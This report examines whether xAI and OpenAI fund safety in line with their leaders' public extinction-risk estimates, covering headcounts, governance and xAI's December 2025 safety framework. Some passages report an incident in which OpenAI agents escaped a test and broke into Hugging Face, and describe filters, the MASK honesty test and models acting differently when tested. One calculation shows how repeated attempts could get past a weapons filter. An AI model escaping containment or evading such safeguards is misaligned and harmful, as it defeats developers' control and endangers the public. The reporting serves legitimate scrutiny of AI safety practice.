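# Extinction-risk warnings and safety investment at xAI and OpenAI

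## What would it mean for safety spending to follow a leader's fear of AI?

xAI and OpenAI are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, xAI through its chatbot Grok and OpenAI through ChatGPT. Leaders of both have warned in public that AI could end human life. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, puts the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10 to 20 percent, yet for most of 2025 his company reportedly had a safety team of two or three people. OpenAI warned of human extinction in July 2023 and promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team, Superalignment, whose task was to learn how to control AI smarter than people. The team reportedly received far less than that, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

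Both cases fit poorly with an expectation many people would find reasonable, that someone who runs a company building a technology they think may kill everyone will spend heavily on preventing that. The corresponding hypothesis, called belief-driven allocation, is that companies whose leaders think AI catastrophe is more likely give a larger share of their resources to safety.

If safety spending follows a leader's fear of AI, companies with more worried leaders should generally devote a larger share of their resources to safety. The share should also rise within a single company when its leader grows more worried and little else changes. An outsider could check both predictions. One company with a frightened leader and a severely underfunded safety team would disprove the claim if it is meant as a rule without exceptions. A tendency could hold despite many such cases, and only a comparison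 across many companies could show it to be false.

### The two companies and who controls them

Musk started xAI in 2023 with a founding team of 12, half of whom had left by February 2026, as Nolan reported in *X-odus* (2026). He has merged xAI with two of his other companies. According to SpaceX's share-offering prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI bought the owner of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX paid entirely in stock, and Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026) cites an estimate that the deal was worth $250 billion.

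The business has changed its name twice since then. It became SpaceXAI on July 6, 2026, and on October 4 Musk promised to rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). Musk has since changed the name on X, on the company's website and in its privacy policy (Cybernews, *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's "super intelligence" demand*). Here, "xAI" refers to the business under all three names.

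Musk has firm control of SpaceX. *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he kept about 82.4 percent of the votes when the company listed in June 2026. He holds a special class of stock with ten votes a share, which lets him decide who sits on the board. SpaceX accounts for both mergers as deals between "entities under common control", meaning that the companies already had the same controlling owner when they combined, so Musk had control in 2025 as well.

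Musk also seems to use that control to manage staff directly. Although Michael Nicolls is president of the AI division, Musk reportedly asked engineers in August 2026 to justify their use of the company's AI chips and warned that people could lose their jobs for wasting them. He told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than scores on performance tests. *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (International Business Times UK, 2026) relays this account from the New York Times, so it is second-hand, but it is consistent with the voting figures.

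Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk left its board in 2018. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donations could provide. Microsoft has since invested more than $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the present structure, which dates from October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a duty to pursue a stated mission and weigh interests beyond those of its shareholders. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the stock, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation controls the Group because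 it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time, not because of its stock. OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in charge after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Altman, the chief executive, is one of eight directors on the Foundation's board, so on paper the other directors can overrule him in a way that Musk cannot be overruled at SpaceX. It is harder to judge how independent the board is in practice. Under the 2025 plan, seven of the eight directors also sat on the board of the Group, the business they oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. A second director was to join him in that position within a year.

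Investors have meanwhile become very important to OpenAI. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that it has since raised another $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, and that a public share offering is expected in 2027. Accounts of the later round conflict, however. dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that at the start of December OpenAI was still working on the round and hoped to raise $20 billion. The October 2025 percentages have probably shifted as new money came in.

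### What counts as safety

People use "safety" for at least four kinds of work, and a company can be good at one and poor at another.

Catastrophic-risk work is research, testing and safeguards aimed at preventing loss of control over AI or its use to cause mass casualties. It includes checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and looking for signs that a model behaves differently when it is being observed. Content safety aims to stop a product from producing abusive, illegal or hateful material. xAI's best-known failures are in content safety. Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, and late that year users flooded X with sexual images it had made of people without their consent, after which xAI said it had changed the chatbot to block them, as Nolan recounts. Better filters and more moderators could fix all of these failures without teaching the company anything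 about biological-weapons risk. A laboratory could also do excellent research on controlling advanced AI and still ship a chatbot that writes slurs.

Security work keeps intruders out of the company's systems and, increasingly, keeps AI agents (models that act on a computer on their own) inside their test environments. It overlaps with work on catastrophic risk, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. But banks and airlines have security teams too, so a large security budget is weak evidence that a company's leaders fear extinction.

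Policy work covers dealings with governments, published safety frameworks and public commitments, and it can cost little. Constantin reports that Musk and five other technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits, on September 29, 2026. Signing it cost nothing, but effective controls would take staff and time.

If safety spending follows a leader's fear of human extinction, the effect should appear mainly in catastrophic-risk work, so that is the best place to test the idea. Counting other kinds of safety work as well can make a company look far more or less careful about extinction risk than it is.

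### Measuring the investment

Headcount is the figure the press reports most often, because former employees can say how many colleagues they had. It usually covers dedicated safety staff, whose main job is safety and who work in a safety team. It leaves out embedded safety work, which people in research or product teams do alongside other duties. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI who left in February 2026, led both research and safety there. He could count as one safety employee, half of one or none, and in a team of two or three that choice changes the total considerably. A headcount also doesn't show how able the people are, or whether they spend their time on catastrophic risk or on hate speech.

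The safety share puts the same number over the company's total, and here growth can mislead. Take an invented company:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 20 | 40 |
| All staff | 500 | 2,000 |
| Safety share | 4% | 2% |

If a company doubles its safety team while quadrupling its total staff, its chief executive can truthfully announce that the team has doubled, even though its share of staff has halved, for example from 4% to 2%. The claim that safety spending follows a leader's fear of AI is about shares, because a share reflects what the leader prioritized with the resources available. Absolute numbers also matter, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes a certain number of people regardless of the company's size. A team may therefore be large enough for its job even as its share shrinks, or too small despite having a respectable share of a tiny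 company.

The total can also change without any decision about safety. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 data annotators, who label material for training AI, according to a report relayed by Infobae. If the company had 1,500 workers before the cut and three of them worked on safety (again, invented figures), the safety share would have risen from 0.2 to 0.3 percent without any hiring.

These disputes are hard to settle by comparing spending, because outsiders rarely see a safety budget and the totals to compare it with are hard to interpret. SpaceX reports its AI business as one segment that includes Grok, the data centres and the whole of X. That segment took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment, according to Tunguz's *SpaceX S1 analysis* (2026). It lost $6.4 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Revenue and loss together imply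 running costs of about $9.6 billion. A hypothetical safety budget of $100 million would be about 1 percent of those costs, or less than half a percent of running costs and capital spending combined. Both totals include the cost of running a social network.

OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information. Cash burn is only the spending that income doesn't cover, so dividing a safety budget by it overstates safety's share of spending. The OpenAI Foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If some of its grants pay for safety research elsewhere, they add to safety spending,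 but the money comes from a charity's funds and doesn't reduce the company's product budget.

Safety spending also includes compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Safety researchers need it to run experiments on large models, and it is scarce enough that giving it to them usually means a real sacrifice. The sacrifice is small, however, when chips are idle. According to International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis used less than half of its capacity during 2025. Idle capacity also makes safety's share harder to interpret. If a data centre has 100 units of compute and 45 are in use, 9 of them for safety experiments, then safety has 9 percent of the capacity but a fifth of the compute in use, and the company could publish either number. SpaceX now rents capacity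 to its rivals Anthropic and Google, with Google contracted to pay $920 million a month from October 2026, so a chip that safety staff use today may be one that a customer would have paid for. The same share of compute can therefore represent very different sacrifices in different years.

Authority to delay a release hardly appears in a budget, yet two people who can stop a launch may do more for safety than fifty who write reports after it. OpenAI gives the Safety and Security Committee a governance role over safety and security practices across the whole organisation, a form of investment that headcount doesn't measure. Such authority is hard to observe until someone uses it. If a committee has never delayed a product, it may have seen nothing that warranted a delay, or its members may have expected that trying would fail or backfire.

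### What a counterexample needs

A company whose leader talks of extinction and whose safety team is small looks like a refutation of belief-driven allocation. It is one only if three premises hold together:

- The leader holds the belief.
- The leader controls the allocation.
- The safety effort is thin by a fair comparison.

Belief is the hardest of these to establish. The public has only a leader's stated risk estimate, the probability of catastrophe he gives in an interview or on stage, which may differ from what he thinks in private. A founder might exaggerate the danger to make his product sound powerful, or play it down before selling shares. A warning from 2023 is also poor evidence of what a leader believed when he approved a budget in 2025.

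Control is easier to document, because votes and board seats show who can set a budget, but a leader with that power may still be unable to fill posts. A safety team may also shrink because its members resign. Ba's departure from xAI was one of at least eight in a few weeks, and Nolan found the exact reasons for them unclear. The headcount would be the same whether a leader tried and failed to hire safety researchers or never opened the posts. At OpenAI, a shortfall might also reflect what directors or investors wanted, in which case it would reveal little about the chief executive's fears.

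A fair comparison has to cover the same kind of safety work in the same year and count people by the same rule. People disagree most about which companies count as similar. xAI is eight years younger than OpenAI, so one could argue for comparing it with OpenAI at the same age, when OpenAI was also small. The counterargument is that the danger comes from the model, regardless of the company's age. If Grok can do roughly what its competitors' models can do, it needs roughly the same testing, and on that view xAI in 2025 should be compared with other companies whose models were about as capable that year.

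## What odds of catastrophe have Musk and OpenAI's leaders given?

Musk has given numerical estimates of the risk several times since 2024. Altman has mostly refused to, and his September 2026 remark about "10 or eight or six" percent only looks like an estimate. OpenAI warned of extinction in 2023 without giving odds. Strictly speaking, only xAI's leader has stated a risk estimate, so any assessment of OpenAI has to rely on how strongly Altman and the company worded their warnings.

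### Musk's figures

In March 2024, Musk told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that there was some chance AI would end humanity. He added that he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance at about 10 or 20 percent.

Musk repeated the range that October at an investment conference in Riyadh. He said AI was most likely going to be great, but there was a chance, which "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he also called AI a significant existential threat there. He probably meant something close to extinction, although "goes bad" could cover many other outcomes. He set no deadline for the bad outcome, but he predicted that AI would match any single human within a year or two, and all humans combined about three years after that.

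On Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025, Musk spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation". The word "only" suggests that he meant the figure to reassure. He probably uses annihilation and going bad to mean the same thing. If he meant them differently, he had become more worried since Riyadh, because annihilation is a narrower event. AI could go badly wrong and still leave people alive.

Musk next spoke at length in July 2026, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him for 90 minutes at a Tesla factory in Texas, the setting described in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Fong, a Hong Kong technology expert, wrote in a newspaper column that Musk gave autonomous systems and robots a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilating humanity. Because this is a columnist's paraphrase, it is better evidence for the range, which matches Musk's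 earlier statements, than for the exact outcome he meant.

In that interview, Musk also said he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten, according to the summary in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Many safety researchers would count that outcome as a catastrophe in itself. But MyJoyOnline reports that Musk called "incredible abundance for all" the most likely outcome and that his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side. He also said he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to.

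On August 15, 2026, the investor Naval Ravikant wrote on X, "You cannot create God and put him on a leash." Musk replied, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he ‘hopes AI is nice to us’* (2026). Musk gave no odds, but his reply suggests he thinks the outcome depends more on what AI turns out to be like than on any control its makers can impose.

### Altman's words, and OpenAI's

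In February 2015, about ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but ranked it lower because it was less likely to kill everyone.

In a blunter remark, usually dated to the same year, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats the remark. Taken literally, it puts the odds of catastrophe above one half, but he was probably at least partly joking.

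In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Royle (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also signed. The statement gave no odds or date and committed no one to spending money. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50 percent, since even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying would justify alarm. Ibrahim would say only that the risk was "not zero" when asked for her own estimate in 2026.

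When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it similarly warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", as quoted by Tech Brew. Here too, OpenAI did not say how likely this was.

Altman later seemed less worried about an AI that sets out to seize power. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than intentional takeover, according to the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. In a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, summarised by Tech Brew, he said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He added that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

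The "vibes" remark is little evidence of how likely Altman thinks catastrophe is, since a person can dislike a research field's methods and culture and still think its subject dangerous. But it does make his 2023 signature weaker evidence that he thinks conventional catastrophic-risk work deserves a large budget.

Altman told a reporter who stopped him on Capitol Hill on July 30, 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "very low". He refused to give a number or a range, saying that anyone who could must be better than he was at statistics or predicting the future (TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026)).

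The remark about 10, 8 or 6 percent came six weeks later, in a week when two Anthropic employees had made news with warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Alyson Shontell, editor-in-chief of Fortune, interviewed Altman in San Francisco that Friday, September 11. The video accompanies her article, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), and Fortune later published an edited transcript, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

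When asked about a 10 percent chance of extinction, Altman said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). He said that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", everyone in the industry had a tremendous responsibility and must act so that "we are not taking any of those numbers of risk" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). He called "a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade" unacceptable (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*, 2026). Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* adds that he denied OpenAI had ever taken such a risk.

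Altman was therefore rejecting a level of risk that someone else had named, not giving 6 to 10 percent as his own estimate of the odds of extinction. The closest he has come to an estimate is "very low," in July, and nothing he said in September contradicts it.

### Why the figures can't be compared

Setting the recent statements side by side shows how little they have in common.

| Date | Speaker | Likelihood | Event | Time limit |
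|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Musk | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| Early 2025 | Musk | 20% | Annihilation | None |
| July 2026 | Musk | 10–20%, second-hand | Annihilation of humanity | None reported |
| July 2026 | Musk | Expects it | Humans no longer in control | Ten years |
| July 2026 | Altman | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
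| September 2026 | Altman | No estimate; 10% "unacceptable" | AI kills everybody | End of the decade |

Insiders call such guesses p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Musk's p(doom) would be well above 50 percent if it included loss of control, because he expects that to happen within ten years. His figure is 10 to 20 percent because he thinks powerful AI will probably treat people well afterwards.

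The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that in a September 2026 post, Altman named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong: humanity losing control of the future to it, which he called "unacceptable", and a few people using it to gain extraordinary power. Altman thus sees losing control to AI as a catastrophe that companies must prevent. Musk gives the higher odds of catastrophe but sounds more relaxed about losing control, which he treats as the probable road to abundance.

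The figures also depend on their time limits. Coxon spoke of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger gave his estimate for the next ten years. The question of a 10 percent chance by the end of the decade seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about 4 percent by the end of 2030, and a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 23 percent over ten years. Musk's annihilation figures have no deadline, so they are consistent with a danger concentrated in the next few years or one spread over a century.

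Nobody has a method for calculating the odds of catastrophe. Axios reports that Hinton, whose range Musk adopted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Two people who both say 20 percent may have taken the figure from the same interview rather than reached it independently.

It also isn't clear what the estimates assume about safety work. Extra money might achieve a lot if Musk's 10 to 20 percent is the danger on the present course, with today's small safety teams, but little if it is the danger that remains after companies have done everything they can. His figures also concern AI in general, so a leader could think the whole industry has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone and still think his own company adds very little to that risk.

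### How steady are the estimates?

Musk's estimate of the odds of catastrophe stayed between 10 and 20 percent from March 2024 to July 2026, whether he was speaking to investors, podcast listeners or a magazine editor. He made the statements of October 2024 and early 2025 just before or early in the period when xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff, so there is little doubt about his public position at the time.

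That steadiness may mean he doesn't think about the number much. AI improved a great deal between Riyadh and the interview with The Economist, and his timetable slipped. In 2024 his forecasts implied that AI would match humanity's combined intelligence by 2029, but by July 2026 he expected AI to surpass it in about 2031. One might expect either change to alter a carefully worked-out estimate, if only slightly.

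Musk's attitude to the risk has changed more than his estimate of it. He signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. By 2026 he was saying that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, and cnyes' *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he added he wouldn't press a stop button if there were one. Then, on September 12, he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down with the words "Dario is right".

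Altman has consistently treated AI as something that could kill everyone, but he has not given a number that can be tracked over time. His view of how likely this is has been harder to follow because his emphasis has changed. In 2015 he wrote of AI as the greatest threat to humanity. In 2025 he worried more about AI's power to persuade people than about it taking over. In September 2026 he told Fortune that companies should not push capabilities much further without progress on safety.

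The latest shift came partly from an incident OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, in which its AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, according to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026), and in late July he said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down. But nine days after the disclosure, he called the odds "very low" on Capitol Hill. The break-in seems to have changed his view of how companies should behave more than his view of the odds of extinction, unless he was choosing his words for lawmakers.

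### Do they mean it?

The best evidence that Musk believes his warnings is how long he has been giving them. According to Teslarati, he invested in the AI laboratory DeepMind in the early 2010s partly to monitor its progress, compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to commercial laboratories. He had no AI chatbot to sell then, so he is unlikely to have invented the fear to help xAI a decade later.

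Musk's later warnings are less persuasive because by then he had something to gain. A pause on giant experiments in 2023 would have held back OpenAI in the year he was starting a competitor. When he spoke in Riyadh, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, and saying that AI might destroy the world also tells investors that it is powerful enough to be worth owning. MyJoyOnline notes that critics made the same point about OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which came as the company was preparing to sell shares.

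Marketing only partly explains the warnings. A founder who wanted to advertise his product's power could promise cures for disease without telling customers that it might kill them. Alarm also invites regulation. Altman complained on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that people building AI had made it seem "scary" by citing a 25 percent chance of destroying the world and then racing ahead anyway (Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). If he thinks alarm puts customers off, he has a commercial reason to say "very low" whatever he believes. He has also said that the thought of people using real fears about AI to restrict it to a small group terrifies him (OKDiario), which gives him a political reason to play down those fears.

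Actions that involve a sacrifice would be better evidence than words. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not offer shares to the public in 2026 because the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment". Safety may have been one motive among several for putting off a sale that could value the company at $1 trillion, but OpenAI would probably have delayed in much the same way without it. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, with the fall in SpaceX's shares after their first jump a major consideration. Global markets were also choppy.

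Musk's proposals in The Economist interview would require even less of the companies. Fortune reports that he suggested the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and review one another's most advanced models before release. These steps could be useful, but someone who thought the danger was negligible could also propose them.

Former colleagues have accused Altman of dishonesty. The New Yorker drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and notes by Amodei. One of Sutskever's memos begins a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour with "Lying", and Amodei reached a similar conclusion. These are accusations, not findings, and Amodei now runs a competitor, but they are still a particular reason to give less weight to what Altman says about his own beliefs, whether alarming or reassuring.

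Musk probably believes that AI carries a substantial risk of killing everyone, even if his figure of 10 to 20 percent is rough. He may not act on that belief. In July 2025, while xAI's safety team was tiny, he said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would want to be there to see it (Hetzner 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

The evidence on Altman supports a weaker claim, that he thinks extinction is possible and serious enough to warn about. It doesn't show that he has thought it likely at any time since OpenAI began. A leader who privately put the odds at "very low" and spent according to that belief would probably set a small safety budget.

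## How many people has xAI had on safety, and what have they produced?

Former employees have supplied almost everything outsiders know about the size of xAI's safety team, including the report that it had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI has publicly described its tests and safeguards, most fully in a December 2025 framework.

### Where the figure comes from

The figure comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from February 2026. The reporters spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and to people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Two of those people, both unnamed, gave the size of the team, and the reporters don't explain how they knew it. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

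The two people were describing a team whose job was to prevent catastrophic harms, such as someone using Grok to build cyberweapons. Their figure is not the number of people who were supposed to block sexual images, the subject of most of the investigation. X had its own safety teams, and a small group of senior leaders at xAI oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour.

Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from 2024 until September 2025, later gave a similar figure under his own name. On October 16, 2026, he told the New York City Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. "Safety training" here probably means teaching Grok to refuse dangerous requests, which would be only part of a safety team's work.

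Kim isn't a neutral witness, since he is suing xAI and now runs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. He could also be one of the Post's two sources, in which case the two figures don't corroborate each other. But he made the claim in public, at a hearing where a company representative also testified, and xAI could easily refute it if its records showed a larger team. xAI probably had about two or three people whose main job was preventing the worst harms.

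### The team as a share of the company

Kim said xAI had 200 technical employees, so two or three people on safety would be 1 to 1.5 percent of them. This is a rough estimate, because Kim gave no date for his total and the company was growing. Including the three senior leaders who left in December 2025 would raise the share to about 2.5 to 3 percent, if the Post's sources had not already counted them.

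The share is much smaller if the total includes data annotators, whom xAI calls AI tutors. xAI reportedly dismissed about 500 of them in September 2025. If Kim's figure of 200 technical employees excludes annotators, the company had at least 700 workers before that cut, and probably more, since it kept some annotators and employed people in other jobs.

| People counted as safety staff | Company total | Safety share |
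|---|---|---|
| 2–3, the reported team | 200 technical staff | 1–1.5% |
| 5–6, adding three senior leaders | 200 technical staff | 2.5–3% |
| 2–3, the reported team | At least 700, with annotators | At most 0.3–0.4% |

Between 1 and 3 percent of xAI's technical staff worked on safety. The technical total is the better base for this share because engineers are the people xAI could have moved to safety work.

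Siddiqui and colleagues call the team a fraction of the dozens who did similar work at OpenAI and other rivals. Company size could explain part of that gap, because a much larger rival could employ dozens of safety staff and the share of its workforce on safety could still fall within xAI's range.

The absolute number is more worrying than the share. To find out whether its model is dangerous, a company has to test it for deception and for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It then has to build safeguards and check that users can't get round them. Two or three people can't cover all of that in depth, although they can run tests that others have designed and hire outside specialists. By comparison, International Business Times UK reports that the team that developed Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, had 60 members when the company disbanded the team in November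 2026.

### Departures and later hiring

Three of xAI's senior safety leaders announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identifies them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training and on reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. None of them gave a reason. The post links their exits to Musk's reported unhappiness with content restrictions, but the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

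After Ba and several colleagues left in early 2026, Musk held a 45-minute all-staff meeting to explain a reorganisation into four product areas, and posted a recording. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, The Verge's article on the departures, quoted a former employee as saying, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." A second former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, this person said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

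Musk gave a different account of the departures, saying xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). He also told critics that everyone's job is safety (MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026)), a reply that doesn't dispute the reported size of the safety team.

"Zero safety" is hard to take literally, since xAI had described filters against weapons requests only weeks earlier. The former employees may have meant that safety staff no longer had any influence. Their complaint about censorship suggests they were thinking mainly of content safety, so their remarks are weak evidence about catastrophic-risk work after the reorganisation.

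The hiring that followed the image scandal seems to have leaned towards content safety as well. Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI was trying to expand its AI safety team and had advertised several safety jobs. One was for someone to build models that detect "violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety", and another was for a manager to handle law enforcement response. These jobs are useful, but filling them would increase the safety headcount without adding anyone who tests for loss of control.

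Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that by June 2026 every co-founder except Musk had left, along with dozens of engineers and specialists, and that Musk had brought in staff from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. Some kind of safety team still existed that October. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior manager of global government affairs, told the New York City Council that her safety team could look into a sexualised image made with Grok, according to The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026). The team's size is unknown, and the combined accounts in SpaceX's share-offering documents give little indication of it.

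### What the framework commits xAI to

xAI (2025) set out its approach to catastrophic risk in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated December 30, 2025. The company states there that the framework complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so it may owe as much to the law as to Musk's fears.

xAI takes its definition of catastrophic risk from the California act. A risk counts if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

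- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An incident could pass this test and still fall far short of extinction. But weapons of mass destruction and loss of control are also the main ways people fear AI could kill everyone.

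xAI's most detailed safety plans concern biological and chemical weapons. With help from outside bodies, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, xAI identified steps that someone making such a weapon would have to take, such as getting round supply controls, acquiring restricted pathogens and using certain laboratory methods. AI filters monitor conversations for these topics and block the answer when they find one.

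xAI also set a limit for release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test that the company developed with SecureBio. That is a real standard, which a model can fail, but it leaves room for a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. In practice attempts aren't independent. A filter may block one topic every time and miss another every time, and an average can't show whether the questions it misses are the dangerous ones.

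xAI's plans for preventing cyberattacks are less detailed. It relied mainly on training Grok to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional to carry out realistic attacks. It was still looking for steps in an attack that it could block, as it had done for biology. The Post gave cyberweapons as its example of the harms that xAI's small team was supposed to prevent.

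xAI committed itself to very little on loss of control, the risk closest to Musk's talk of annihilation. It called the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Its one numerical limit is that a model must be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Even a score well below that limit would not show that people could keep control of a highly capable model, because control depends on more than honesty in a test. xAI also acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

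The company also reported that its models did not show high levels of worrying tendencies in real-world use, but gave no figures. It counted Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the public can see what the chatbot writes there and xAI can respond quickly. Public scrutiny can catch a rude or biased answer, but it is much less useful against someone asking for weapons advice in a private chat. xAI noted that private use limits what reports from the public can reveal.

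Much of the wording leaves xAI free to decide later. The company "may" temporarily shut down a running system that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It "may" also publish benchmark results and reviews of whether it follows its own rules, with redactions. It also said that the benefits of a release could outweigh a risk found through a benchmark. Its promises about internal procedures are firmer. Designated "risk owners" must address the risks assigned to them and carry out regular audits, and employees can report violations anonymously with protection from retaliation.

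A very small team could have produced most of this. The four tests xAI lists for dangerous knowledge and skills are public benchmarks, which take far less work to run than to design, and outside specialists helped with the biology. xAI also wrote that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training. If its managers believed that, they may have seen less need for safety staff.

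### Grok 4 and the missing report

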